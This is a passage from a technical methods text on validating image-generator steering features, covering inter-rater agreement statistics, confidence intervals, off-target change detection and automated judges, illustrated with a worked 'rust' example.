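Agreement can differ greatly between attributes even when the raters and the procedure stay the same. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) steers image generators so that prompts such as "a photo of a nurse" produce a more even mix of people. Two members of the lab labelled 600 images without knowing which came from a steered model, and they could mark an image as uncertain. Each kappa below is based on 100 images.

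| Attribute | SDXL | SANA |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (two labels) | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Eyeglasses (two labels) | 0.978 | 1.000 |
| Race (five labels) | 0.711 | 0.731 |

On race, the raters gave the same label to about 79 per cent of the SDXL images and 80 per cent of the SANA images. Raw agreement is lower than in the "rust" example, but kappa is more than twice as high because the answers were spread over five labels. The agreement expected by chance was therefore only about 26 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for "rust".

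Gaintseva and colleagues attribute the lower figures for race to the difficulty of judging it from a single portrait. The number of labels may also lower the figures, since five options offer more ways to disagree than two. A deeper problem with validity is that a generated person has no ancestry for the label to match. Agreement on race here measures how far two people from one lab share visual conventions. Geijer and colleagues suggest including raters with different levels of experience so that the results apply more widely.

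### Many raters, missing answers and ordered scales

*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to any fixed number of raters per item. Its $p_o$ is the average agreement over all pairs of raters, and its $p_e$ is calculated from the pooled answer rates. For "rust", the pooled rates are 0.875 and 0.125, so $p_e = 0.875^2 + 0.125^2 \approx 0.781$ and the coefficient is again 0.31. Different people can rate different items, which suits crowdsourcing, but every item needs the same number of ratings.

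*Krippendorff's alpha* can handle missing ratings. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ that would result from pairing all the answers at random:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The two raters gave 200 answers, 175 "yes" and 25 "no", so

$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 175 \times 25}{200 \times 199} \approx 0.220 \qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{0.15}{0.220} \approx 0.32$$

Alpha excludes only items with a single rating. It can also account for how far apart two answers are. The version that squares distances counts a disagreement between 1 and 5 on a five-point rust scale sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2. Cohen's kappa and AC1 also have weighted versions for ordered scales, and the weighted version of AC1 is called AC2.

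| Coefficient | Best suited to | "Rust" example |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | A first look at two raters' answers | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters; ordered scales if weighted | 0.31 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Many raters, unordered categories, no missing ratings | 0.31 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, missing ratings, any kind of scale | 0.32 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more raters, unordered categories, lopsided answers (disputed) | 0.81 |
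| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, especially averages over raters | Not calculated |

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha do not solve the problem that arises when one answer is much more common than the others. Ordinary correlation cannot replace these measures. If one rater always scores an image two points lower than another, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never agree.

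### Reliable averages from less reliable raters

When raters give scores, researchers often use the average, which can be much more reliable than any one person's score. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures this. In simplified form, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between items}}{\text{variance between items} + \text{error variance}}$$

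*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) lists ten forms of the ICC, which can give different results for the same data. Some forms measure *consistency*, which ignores differences in how strict raters are, while others measure *absolute agreement*, which counts those differences as error. The forms also differ in whether they estimate the reliability of a single rater or of an average across raters. A reported ICC is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which form they used.

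The choice between a single rater and an average makes a large difference in Perrett, Bouchard and McCarthy (2026), in *neuralCAD-Edit*. This benchmark tests how well AI models and human experts carry out requested changes to 3D engineering designs. Five experts scored each edit from 1 to 7. The ICC for the mean of the five scores, in its absolute-agreement form, was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.87 to 0.89. The paper gives no figure for a single rater, but one follows from the standard relation between the reliability $r$ of one rater and $R$ of the mean of $k$ raters:

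$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r} \qquad r = \frac{R}{k - (k-1)R} = \frac{0.88}{5 - 4 \times 0.88} \approx 0.59$$

About 40 per cent of the variation in one expert's scores therefore does not come from real differences between the edits. A team that relied on the 0.88 figure but hired only one expert per edit would get much noisier scores than it expected. The figure does not exactly apply to the benchmark's own results either, because Perrett and colleagues report the median of the five scores rather than the mean.

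The ICC also depends on how much the items differ. The edits in the benchmark ranged from broken models to expert work, which made them easier to tell apart. If the standard deviation of their true quality had been half as large and the raters had made the same errors, the ICC for the mean of five ratings would have been about 0.65. Likewise, raters will look more reliable if they score the "rust" feature at all five strengths than if they score only the highest.

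### Why raters disagree

An agreement coefficient doesn't show why raters disagree. They may be careless, understand the question differently, or actually see different things.

Carelessness alone could explain the 85 per cent agreement on "rust". Suppose two raters see exactly the same thing in every pair, but each presses the wrong button 8 per cent of the time. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

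$$0.92^2 + 0.08^2 \approx 0.85$$

*Repeated items* can test whether careless slips explain the disagreement between two raters. If they do, a rater who judges some pairs twice will disagree with their own earlier answers about as often as with the other rater's. If each rater repeats 98 per cent of their own answers but the two agree on only 85 per cent of pairs, slips can't be the main cause. The repeats should come well after the originals, with left and right swapped, so that raters can't rely on remembering their earlier answers. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of medical scans, reports both kinds of agreement.

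*Catch trials* are comparisons with an obvious answer, such as a clean gate beside a heavily corroded one. They expose raters who aren't paying attention, including those who always give the same answer and so would pass a test of repeated items. Researchers need to set the rule for excluding raters before they see the results, because otherwise they may be tempted to drop those who saw no rust.

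Attentive, self-consistent raters can still disagree if the question is vague. One may count an orange stain as rust, while another requires flaking metal. In *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (Sugiyama, Oyama and Kataoka, 2026), three raters followed a written codebook to judge the same 440 edited worksheets by both a strict standard and a loose one. All three agreed on 95.5 per cent of the images under the strict standard (Fleiss' kappa 0.894) but only 88.9 per cent under the loose one (kappa 0.783), probably because a looser standard leaves more borderline cases to the rater's discretion, even with written rules.

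Describing each point on a scale in words can help raters agree. On the scale Perrett and colleagues used to rate how well an edit follows instructions, 2 means that the edit does nothing and 5 means that it does what was requested, with small errors or omissions. A rust scale could similarly distinguish discolouration, visible corrosion and metal that has rusted through. However, a more detailed definition can lead raters to look for what the researchers expect, so it should describe what counts as rust without giving clues about which images have it.

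Raters may also have different thresholds for saying yes. In the example, the 15 split pairs divide 8 to 7, which gives no sign that one rater is more lenient. If only rater A had said yes in all 15, A would have been more willing to report rust, but kappa would have been 0.35, hardly different from the actual 0.31. Researchers therefore have to look at the two kinds of split separately to detect this difference. Asking raters to choose the rustier image, with no option to say that there is no difference, removes most of this problem. If they agree on that choice but not on whether the difference is clear, they probably see the same thing and have different standards.

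Disagreement that remains after these checks may reflect real differences in perception. Someone with red-green colour blindness may miss orange stains on green paint, and a metalworker may recognise a kind of corrosion that others mistake for dirt. Treating such differences as noise and hiding them in a majority vote would be a mistake. If half of the viewers reliably see rust and the other half reliably don't, the control claim holds for only some viewers and should be stated that way.

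### Where the cut-offs come from

Many studies compare their coefficient with a fixed cut-off, often 0.6 or 0.8. These numbers come largely from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977, in which values from 0.21 to 0.40 are fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and 0.81 to 1 almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out, but still thought them useful. For the ICC, Koo and Li suggest dividing lines at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, but state that there is no standard value for acceptable reliability.

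On the Landis and Koch scale, the "rust" raters' agreement is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. The labels can also differ with real data. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) reports a kappa of 0.57 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.76 ("substantial") for one pair of raters diagnosing personality disorders. Vach and Gerke argue that the scale should never be applied to AC1, because it was designed for kappa and AC1 is usually higher. The study of white blood cell scans nevertheless counts 0.80 or more as excellent for both.

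Passing a cut-off is a weak reason to accept a label, even when researchers use the right coefficient. Adding zero-strength and control pairs raised kappa from 0.31 to 0.70, past the 0.6 cut-off, even though the raters judged steered pairs no better. The reliability researchers need also depends on how they will use the answers. They can use noisy raters to estimate an average over 200 pairs, but not to make a decision about a single image. And a wrong label can pass any cut-off if the raters make the same mistake.

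### Confidence intervals

A coefficient from 100 pairs is also not precise to two decimal places. If the pairs are independent, the approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the "rust" kappa of 0.31 is 0.05 to 0.58, or from "slight" to "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale. The interval for AC1 is narrower, at 0.71 to 0.91, because AC1 depends less on the five pairs to which both raters said no. For the mixed set of 200 pairs, the interval for kappa is 0.60 to 0.80.

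These intervals are probably too narrow, because pairs that share a prompt tend to be similar. If rust is hard to see on one gate, it will probably be hard to see on the same gate with a different seed. Suppose the 100 pairs come from 20 prompts with five seeds each, and the correlation within a prompt is 0.3. The variance then grows by a factor of about $1 + (5-1) \times 0.3 = 2.2$, and the interval for kappa widens to between −0.08 and 0.71, so the data would be compatible with no agreement beyond chance.

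Statistical software may not warn about any of this. Gwet, in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, shows that the usual variance formula for Fleiss' kappa, which packages such as SPSS have used, is not valid for confidence intervals at all. A safer method is the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. In a study of many features, each round works as follows:

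1. Draw features at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each drawn feature, draw prompts in the same way.
3. Keep all the seeds, strengths, control pairs and raters' answers that belong to each drawn prompt.
4. Recalculate the coefficient.

After a few thousand rounds of resampling whole scenes, the middle 95 per cent of the results gives the 95 per cent interval. Resampling individual answers instead would treat 100 answers about one gate as if they were about 100 different scenes.

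If the researchers study only the "rust" feature, they can resample its prompts but not features. The interval then describes how agreement might vary with new prompts for "rust", and it can't support a general claim about how well people agree on visual features. Similarly, two raters are too few to show how much agreement would change with a different pair, however many images they judge.

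## Finding changes that the label does not mention

If researchers ask raters only about rust, the raters can agree perfectly and still never mention that the grass behind the gate has turned brown. Claiming that a feature controls rust also implies that little else changes, so researchers have to look for changes that nobody predicted. To do this, they have to decide which changes count as off-target, which is difficult.

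### What counts as off-target

When steering with a feature labelled "rust" turns a grey gate brown, the colour change could be part of the target effect, because rust is brown. It could also be a side effect, if the feature adds corrosion but also tints the whole picture. Or the feature could actually represent brown, and the gate looks rusty only because old metal that has turned brown is usually rusty.

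Real features raise the same problem. In the image generator SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues found a feature they described as an animal hair texture. In a picture of a sloth in a tuxedo, turning the feature down gave less grey hair, and turning it up gave more brown hair. One picture isn't enough to tell whether the feature represents a kind of hair that happens to be brown or just the colour brown.

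Varied prompts can separate the three readings of "rust", because each reading predicts something different:

| Picture | Brown is part of rust | Brown is a side effect | The feature means "brown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey steel gate on grass | Gate corrodes, grass stays green | Gate corrodes, grass turns brown | Gate and grass turn brown, no corrosion |
| White cotton shirt | Little change | Shirt turns brown | Shirt turns brown |
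| Gate painted brown | Gate corrodes | Gate corrodes | Little change |

Testing the feature on a shirt shows whether it adds the colour where there is no metal to rust, and testing it on a gate that is already brown shows whether it changes anything besides colour. For each pair of images, raters can choose between "rust" and foil labels such as "brown paint". If the feature turns out to control only colour, researchers could keep the label "rust", which is also the name of a colour, as long as they say which meaning they intend.

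Researchers should decide which changes to allow before they see the results, or they can excuse almost any change as part of the concept. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026), which presents an image-editing benchmark, generates a checklist from the instruction and the original image before scoring, and uses the same list for every model. Changes that the instruction requests do not count as preservation errors. A feature has no instruction, so researchers would write the list from its label. For "rust", they might allow pitting, flaking paint and brown or orange colour on metal, but not a brown tint elsewhere, a reshaped gate or a cloudier sky. For "weathered metal", they would also have to allow faded paint. A broad label therefore makes a feature look more precise, because fewer changes count as off-target.

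### Distance across the whole image

The simplest measure is a single distance between the steered and unsteered images, usually LPIPS, but it does not separate wanted from unwanted change. Suppose the gate fills 20 per cent of the picture. In one steered image, the average local distance is 0.60 on the gate and zero everywhere else. In another, it is 0.40 on the gate and 0.05 elsewhere, because the whole scene has a slight brown tint. Both images have an overall distance of 0.12.

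RIEBench, a benchmark that Surkov and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, sets this distance against the success of the edit. They run the generator twice from the same noise, with prompts that differ in one respect, such as a pig with big eyes and a bunny with big eyes. A segmentation model outlines both animals. For each feature $i$, the researchers then compare its share of all feature activity inside the two outlines:

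$$\gamma_i = \frac{s_i^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{pig}}} - \frac{s_i^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{bunny}}}$$

They regenerate the bunny picture, adding the features with the highest $\gamma$ and subtracting those with the lowest. If the transfer works, the bunny looks more like a pig. They vary the strength and number of features, and plot each result's CLIP similarity to the pig prompt against its LPIPS distance from the original picture. A good method increases the similarity a lot while keeping the distance small.

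The benchmark covers nine types of edit: changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing content, pose, colour, material, background or style. The researchers checked each pair by hand and kept those that showed the right things and had outlines that selected them. This left 296 examples, with between 20 and 47 of each type.

Surkov and colleagues compared SAE features with individual neurons and with a simple baseline that uses no SAE. The baseline adds the average activations from inside one outline and subtracts those from inside the other. They report no significant differences in most categories, although they name exceptions in five of the nine. Neurons did best at changing objects when a larger distance was acceptable. SAE features and the baseline beat neurons at changing content, colour, material and style. No method changed poses well.

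The clearest advantage of SAE features was that the researchers needed far fewer of them, 40 to 640 compared with 12,800 to 204,800 neurons. The four parts of the network they studied have 204,800 neurons in total. The baseline's good results are less surprising than they may seem, because transferring more and more SAE features becomes equivalent to transferring the activations directly, apart from the SAE's reconstruction error.

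A feature can do well on this plot and still have the wrong label, because the experiment doesn't use labels. It selects features by their activity and moves at least dozens of them together, so the score measures the effect of the group. Single neurons seldom have a clear meaning, yet large groups of them did as well as SAE features in several categories, so a method can succeed even if none of its units is interpretable. The CLIP score is also uncertain evidence, since a brown gate might match "a rusty gate" about as well as a corroded one. Some of the precision comes from the segmentation model, whose outlines restrict where the edit happens.

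Another result from the same study suggests that colour will be hard to separate from rust. Colour edits and material edits both relied most on features from the same part of SDXL Turbo. Researchers may therefore be unable to produce rust without its colour just by steering a different layer.

### Change outside a mask

Xu and colleagues measure the target region and the rest of the picture separately. For the target, they cut the same box $C$ out of the steered image $I$ and the unsteered image $I_0$, and record how much the SigLIP 2 similarity $S$ to the target phrase $q$ has risen:

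$$\Delta_{\text{target}} = S(C(I), q) - S(C(I_0), q)$$

For the rest, they widen the mask by 12 pixels and average the local LPIPS distance over everything outside it. This measure distinguishes the two example images above, which score 0 and 0.05.

The 1,000 test cases are divided equally among colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance, and local state or geometry. The steering tests use only the 30 SAEs from the middle layer, out of 150 in total. Fifteen are for SANA-Sprint and 15 for Nitro-1-PixArt, both fast generators. A third generator, SANA, reuses the SANA-Sprint features.

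The table compares these features with two reference methods that use a full prompt for the desired image. One generates a new image from that prompt with the same starting noise. The other steers with the difference between the activations for the old and new prompts, averaged over the target region. The SAE figures are averages over 15 SAEs, using the features that the researchers picked by subtraction ("red dress" minus "dress").

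| Generator | Method | Target gain | Change outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | One SAE feature | 0.031 | 0.160 |
| | Activation difference | 0.039 | 0.147 |
| | New prompt | 0.038 | 0.393 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | One SAE feature | 0.020 | 0.052 |
| | Activation difference | 0.029 | 0.060 |
| | New prompt | 0.036 | 0.290 |
| SANA | One SAE feature | 0.028 | 0.239 |
| | Activation difference | 0.035 | 0.219 |
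| | New prompt | 0.039 | 0.421 |

Changing the prompt altered the surroundings far more than steering with either a single SAE feature or an activation difference. But on both SANA models, the single feature produced less of the target and changed more elsewhere than the activation difference, so using one SAE feature does not guarantee a cleaner edit. The same features changed the surroundings more in SANA than in SANA-Sprint, so researchers who move a feature to another generator need to test it again for off-target changes.

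Xu and colleagues kept the highest-scoring strength for each case, so the table may overstate both the target gain and how disruptive the features need to be. They tried ten strengths from 0.05 to 1.5 and used the change outside the mask only to break ties. In the "red dress" example, if noise had made the score at 0.30 slightly higher than at 0.15, their rule would have chosen 0.30, even though the change outside the mask was nearly twice as large. Researchers could instead use separate prompts to fix the strength in advance, choosing the weakest setting that gives, say, 90 per cent of the largest gain.

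SigLIP 2 also picks the feature, helps choose the strength and scores the result. If it confuses brown with rust, the same mistake affects all three steps.

Measuring only outside a mask also misses unwanted changes inside it. *DLEBench* (2026), a benchmark for edits to small objects, includes a request to turn a blue dustpan red. The editing model got the colour right but also changed the dustpan's shape, an error classed as "over modification" in the evaluation. Some judges' instructions create the same gap. *GEditBench v2* (2026) tells its judge to work out what the edit was meant to change, ignore that area, and look for changes everywhere else, including shifts in colour and lighting. To find changes inside the target, researchers can outline the gate separately in both images and check how well the outlines overlap. They can also ask raters to compare close-ups.

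Another problem with the target score is that the box around an object with gaps, such as a gate, includes some of the background. If the grass visible between the bars turns brown, the similarity to "rusty gate" may rise, and an off-target change would then count as success.

Steering only inside a mask can also hide a wrong label. A feature that means "brown" would turn the gate brown and leave the grass unchanged, because the researchers never applied it there. A masked test can check whether a designer can use the feature on one object, but researchers also need to steer the whole image to check what the feature means.

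### Checking listed attributes and objects

A classifier can check for particular side effects, such as whether people look older or the picture's style has changed, but it has to be accurate on the generator's images. In a separate experiment on suppressing artistic styles, Xu and colleagues found that an existing style classifier was right on only 9.9 per cent of images from SANA-Sprint and 9.5 per cent of those from Nitro-1-PixArt. Training a new classifier for each generator raised these figures to 77.5 and 66.7 per cent. Classifiers trained on the other generator's images reached only 51.1 and 52.6 per cent.

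The researchers kept only the ten styles, out of 50, that the classifiers recognised reliably in both generators. For each style, they turned down one feature and measured how often the target style disappeared, how often the other nine styles remained recognisable, and how often the main object remained recognisable. Among the SAEs that scored at least 90 per cent on both preservation measures, the best suppressed the target style in 53.8 per cent of SANA-Sprint images and 44.0 per cent of Nitro images. When the researchers turned down a feature for a different style as a control, the figures fell to 3.5 and 1.2 per cent. This is good evidence that the effect is specific to the style. But a picture of a dog passes the object test as long as it still shows a dog, even a different one in a different pose. The three measures also would not detect a change that nobody had thought to list, such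 as a new tree in the background.

Going through the picture object by object catches more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EdiVal-Agent*, evaluate models that edit images from written instructions. A vision-language model lists the visible objects with their colours and materials, and an object detector confirms and locates them. The system keeps track of which objects the instructions have not touched. It then compares these objects and the background before and after editing:

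$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{2}\left(s_{\text{bg}} + \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{o \in U} s_o\right)$$

Here $U$ is the set of objects that should not have changed, $s_o$ is the similarity of object $o$ in the two images, and $s_{\text{bg}}$ is the similarity of the background with all listed objects removed.

In a steering test, $U$ would contain everything except the gate. Suppose it contains a car, a bench, a dog and a letterbox, and steering makes the car look rusty too. The car's similarity falls to 0.6, while everything else stays at 1. The average over the four objects is 0.9, and the overall score is 0.95. The car counts as much as a larger object would, whereas the change to it might barely affect a distance averaged over the whole background. Still, a score of 0.95 is high enough that readers could miss the change, so researchers should report the lowest object score as well as the average.

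If the vision-language model leaves the letterbox off its list, this check treats the letterbox as part of the background. The check also excludes the object that the edit is supposed to change, so it would not have caught the misshapen dustpan. The final score emphasises similarity of meaning, so it may not reflect a slight change of colour. Chen and colleagues report 81.3 per cent agreement with human ratings for a separate score of how well the editor followed instructions, which does not validate the consistency score.

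Their results also show that a general rating of image quality is no substitute for checking what else changed, because an off-target change can raise the rating. When they asked GPT-Image-1 to change a background to a library, it tended to make the rest of the picture more attractive too, which raised the picture's quality score.

### Asking a model to find the differences

All of these checks require someone to say in advance where to look or what to look for. Researchers could instead show a vision-language model both images and ask what has changed. This would be useful only if the model can detect the kinds of change that steering causes.

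*VDIFF-BENCH* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,756 questions about 1,543 pairs of similar images. Each question offers four statements: a real difference, two plausible but false ones, and a statement that the images are the same. Four of the ten types of change it covers are low-level changes in appearance: a tint over the whole image, noise, texture and lighting. These matter for a feature labelled "rust", because if it actually means "brown" or "old", it could easily change the tint or texture of the whole scene.

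The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the four low-level types, for all four together, and for objects that appear or vanish. The last column shows how often each model answered that the images were the same, across all questions.

| Model | Tint | Texture | Lighting | All low-level | Objects | "No difference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4 | 87.6 | 87.2 | 90.0 | 75.1 | 1.6 |
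| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.7 | 83.1 | 90.8 | 89.7 | 79.6 | 0.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 88.8 | 73.6 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.7 | 83.1 | 76.4 | 85.1 | 61.7 | 5.2 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision | 91.8 | 76.8 | 76.9 | 84.8 | 72.6 | 1.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 82.3 | 78.5 | 73.8 | 82.8 | 64.2 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.8 | 26.6 | 61.0 | 57.5 | 44.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 87.1 | 15.3 | 55.9 | 40.7 | 68.7 | 21.8 |
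| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.8 | 8.5 | 55.4 | 33.3 | 53.2 | 24.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 6.1 | 3.4 | 44.6 | 16.0 | 52.7 | 36.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.4 | 5.1 | 18.5 | 8.7 | 32.8 | 43.1 |

The best models found most low-level changes, but the weakest missed nearly all of them. Grok 4.3 and the three smallest models answered "no difference" on 48.1 to 80.9 per cent of low-level questions. Grok got 96.4 per cent of questions about motion right but only 5.3 per cent of those about noise, so good results on one kind of change do not guarantee good results on another. Researchers therefore need to test the model they plan to use on the kinds of change they care about.

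These figures probably overstate how well the models would list differences unaided. In the test, one of the options describes the change, so the model only has to recognise it. The wording of the options can also reveal the answer. A rule based only on capital letters and punctuation scored 61.2 per cent on objects that appear or vanish, almost the same as GPT-5.4. This column is therefore weak evidence of what the models detected in the images, although GPT-5.4 may not have relied on such clues.

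Every pair in the benchmark contains a real change, so it also can't be used to measure how often a model reports a change between two identical images. Zero-strength pairs can be used to measure this, as long as the two images are identical.

A simple program may detect a uniform tint better than a model does. Wan and colleagues limited their tints to 12 levels out of 255 in each colour channel. LLaVA-OneVision recognised only 1.4 per cent of them, though a program that compares average colours would find them easily. The program does need a suitable rule, because the one that *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) uses to locate an edit when no mask is available would miss all of these tints. It marks only pixels that differ by more than 15 levels, then keeps the largest connected patch.

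### A detector that never sees the instruction

*What Changed?* (Baraldi, Bucciarelli et al., 2025) presents a two-stage model trained specifically to find differences. A detector receives both images and lists each object that has been added, removed or altered, with a box around it. It does not receive the editing instruction, so the instruction can't influence what it finds. A separate model then receives the instruction and decides whether each difference fits it.

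The researchers trained the detector first on 118,000 pairs of similar photographs with known objects, then on 97,000 pairs in which software had added, removed or altered objects at known places. They tested it on 800 edited images in which they had marked the differences by hand. They measured average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the marked differences, adds fewer false ones, and draws its boxes more accurately. The detector scored 22.3 out of 100, or 40.1 when a box had to overlap the correct one by only half. Two other vision-language models trained in the same way scored 2.3 and 5.2 on the stricter measure.

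Finding the changes is the harder part of the task. The second model judged 85.4 per cent of the differences correctly when the researchers supplied the correct ones, but average precision was only 15.5 when it used the detector's boxes.

The system was better at comparing editing models than at finding every change in one image. Ten people rated how well 1,000 edited images from five editing models preserved the background. The table compares their ratings with the average share of the picture that the system marked as unwanted change.

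| Editor | Unwanted change (% of area) | Human rating of preservation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| HIVE | 40.5 | 3.1 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 32.1 | 3.3 |
| MagicBrush | 23.1 | 3.9 |
| MGIE | 21.6 | 3.8 |
| InstructDiffusion | 19.1 | 4.0 |

The two rankings agree except on the order of MagicBrush and MGIE, which are close on both measures. This is limited evidence because it covers only five editors. The system also found no change in 44.0 per cent of InstructPix2Pix's images, whereas people's ratings implied no change in only 22.0 per cent, so the system probably missed many small edits.

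For steering, the detector's main limitation is that it looks for changes to objects, so it has nothing to draw a box around when the whole scene takes on a brown tint. The researchers also compressed the training images at random to keep the detector from relying on faint traces left by the editing software, which may make it less sensitive to fine changes in texture. But the two-stage design is useful even without this detector. People or a general-purpose model can list the differences before receiving the feature's label, which makes the label less likely to bias the list.

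### Combining the checks

Pixel measures take little compute, so researchers can apply them to all 1,000 matched pairs for the "rust" feature. They can measure colour, brightness and LPIPS separately on the gate and on everything else, and do the same for control directions. Colour and brightness have an advantage over LPIPS here because their changes can be positive or negative. If steering makes some backgrounds browner and others greener, those shifts cancel out on average, whereas LPIPS distances are never negative and so cannot cancel.

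Suppose the background becomes browner by 2 levels out of 255 on average, with a standard deviation of 6 between pairs. Nobody would notice this in a single picture. But over the 200 pairs at the highest strength, the standard error is $6/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.4$ if the pairs are independent, so the shift is clearly real. It may be too small to bother a user, but it is reason to suspect that the feature is partly about colour.

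Pixel measures can't identify changes such as a missing bench or a new handle on the gate. To find these, the researchers need to give a vision-language model both images in random order, without the label, and have it list the differences. They should include pairs made at zero strength and pairs made with control directions. Someone else then compares each difference with the list of allowed changes.

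If the lists include brown grass for 58 of the 200 steered pairs and 6 of the 200 control pairs, the feature probably causes it. If they include rearranged leaves for 90 steered pairs and 85 control pairs, the feature is probably not the cause, because the two counts are similar.

People then need to check some pairs in which the model reported an off-target change and some in which it didn't. Checking only the reported changes would expose false alarms but not misses, and researchers need both to correct the overall rate. If people check only 40 randomly chosen pairs that the model passed and find nothing wrong, up to about 7 per cent of such pairs could still contain an off-target change, at 95 per cent confidence. People also overlook changes. When Wan and colleagues asked experts to list all the differences in picture puzzles, they had another expert check every list. Showing the two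 images alternately in the same place can make small changes easier to spot.

An off-target change that recurs may show that the label is wrong. If brown grass, faded signs and cracked walls appear repeatedly in the lists, the feature may stand for age or decay, which shows up as rust on a gate. The researchers should then add "old and decayed" to the labels under test and compare it with "rust" on new prompts.

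## How judges score an edit, and how closely they match people

In the "rust" example, people have rated only 100 of the 1,000 matched pairs, and a judge could rate the other 900. How much researchers can trust its ratings depends on which images they give it, what they ask, and how often people would agree with its answers. Most of the evidence on agreement with people comes from *instructed edits* rather than steering. In an instructed edit, someone tells an editing model in words what to change.

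### Embedding similarity

The cheapest automatic scores involve no question at all. CLIP similarity compares the steered image with a phrase such as "a rusty gate", but a picture of an old harbour may fit the phrase well even without steering. A *directional* score compares the change in the image with a change in wording. Alimohammadi, Izadpanah and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, used one to test a system that copies chosen edits from one photograph to another. Adapted to steering, the score is

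$$\cos\big(\phi_I(I_\alpha) - \phi_I(I_0),\;\; \phi_T(\text{“a photo with rust”}) - \phi_T(\text{“a photo”})\big)$$

Here $I_0$ and $I_\alpha$ are the unsteered and steered images, and $\phi_I$ and $\phi_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. The score would be 1 if the image moved in the same direction as the words, but real scores are much lower. The best system in *SIA* averaged 0.171 and the worst 0.023, so a score for "rust" is hard to interpret without a control direction's score for comparison. The cosine also does not measure the size of the change, so a trace of rust and a fully corroded gate can score the same.

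Zeng and colleagues used pictures in place of words. They had an editing model turn each unsteered image into two references, one for each pole of the concept, and measured the DreamSim distance $d$ from the steered image $I$ to both:

$$\text{pole score} = 100 \cdot \frac{d(I, R^-)}{d(I, R^+) + d(I, R^-)}$$

For "rust", $R^+$ would be the same gate edited to look rusty and $R^-$ the gate edited to look clean. A steered gate at a distance of 0.2 from the rusty version and 0.3 from the clean one scores 60. A score of 50 means the steered gate is equally far from both. In one of the three models, the scores for size and depth were above 50 at every steering strength but did not change with strength, so steering wasn't what raised them above 50. Researchers therefore need to check how the score changes with strength, not just whether it exceeds 50.

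### A rubric for one edit

A judge can also rate a single edit against written criteria. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, developed faint noise that people can add to their photographs to stop AI models from editing them. To find out which edits succeeded anyway, they gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the original image, the edited image, the instruction, a description of the original scene and a description of the intended result. They told it to answer "yes" only if the edit met four conditions:

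- The requested change is clearly present and correct.
- There are no important changes that nobody requested.
- People and objects keep their identity.
- There are no major visual defects.

A steered image comes with no instruction or description of the intended result. Researchers would have to write both from the feature's label, so if the label is wrong, the judge will score the image against the wrong standard.

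Numerical scales promise more detail than "yes" or "no", but models do not always use them well. When Zeng and colleagues asked a judge to rate damage to images on a numerical scale, it returned 1 for nearly every image. They switched to three verdicts: "intact", "partly broken" and "broken". *Uniworld-V2* (2025) describes a different problem, which is that whole-number scores are too coarse for subtle improvements. One remedy is to read off the probability $p(k)$ that the model gives to each possible score $k$ and take the average:

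$$\bar{s} = \sum_k k\,p(k)$$

Suppose a judge gives two steered images of gates a 3 for rust. It put 10 per cent of the probability on 4 for the first image and 45 per cent for the second, with the rest on 3. The probability-weighted averages are 3.10 and 3.45, so using them separates two images that had the same score. They don't show whether people would see the same difference.

### Describing the image before rating it

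The system in *SIA* receives a photograph before and after several edits, and has to apply only some of those edits to a new photograph. Alimohammadi and colleagues give the judge all three photographs and the system's output, together with one list of edits that should appear and another of edits that should not. The judge then works in three steps:

1. It briefly describes the output.
2. For each edit on the lists, it describes what changed in the example and what changed in the new photograph. It then chooses a label: (a) the same specific change, (b) a different change to the same aspect, or (c) no change.
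3. It converts the label into a score using a fixed table. A wanted edit scores 9–10 for (a), 5–7 for (b) and 1 for (c). An unwanted edit scores 1, 4–6 and 9–10.

The description should keep the judge from reporting an edit just because it is on the list, which is the same error as label bias in people. The fixed table is used because overall ratings tend to be noisy and hard to reproduce. The judges still sometimes broke the rules by giving a high score to an edit they had marked as absent, so the researchers capped the score in those cases.

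The judge receives the lists in the same prompt as the images, so it reads them before writing its description. For "rust", it would be safer to use a two-stage design like that of *What Changed?* and withhold the label and lists until the second stage. The wanted list would include "rust on the gate", and the unwanted list would include "brown grass" and "reshaped gate", so one procedure would cover both the target effect and the off-target changes researchers thought of. Label (b) could stand for metal that has turned brown without corroding.

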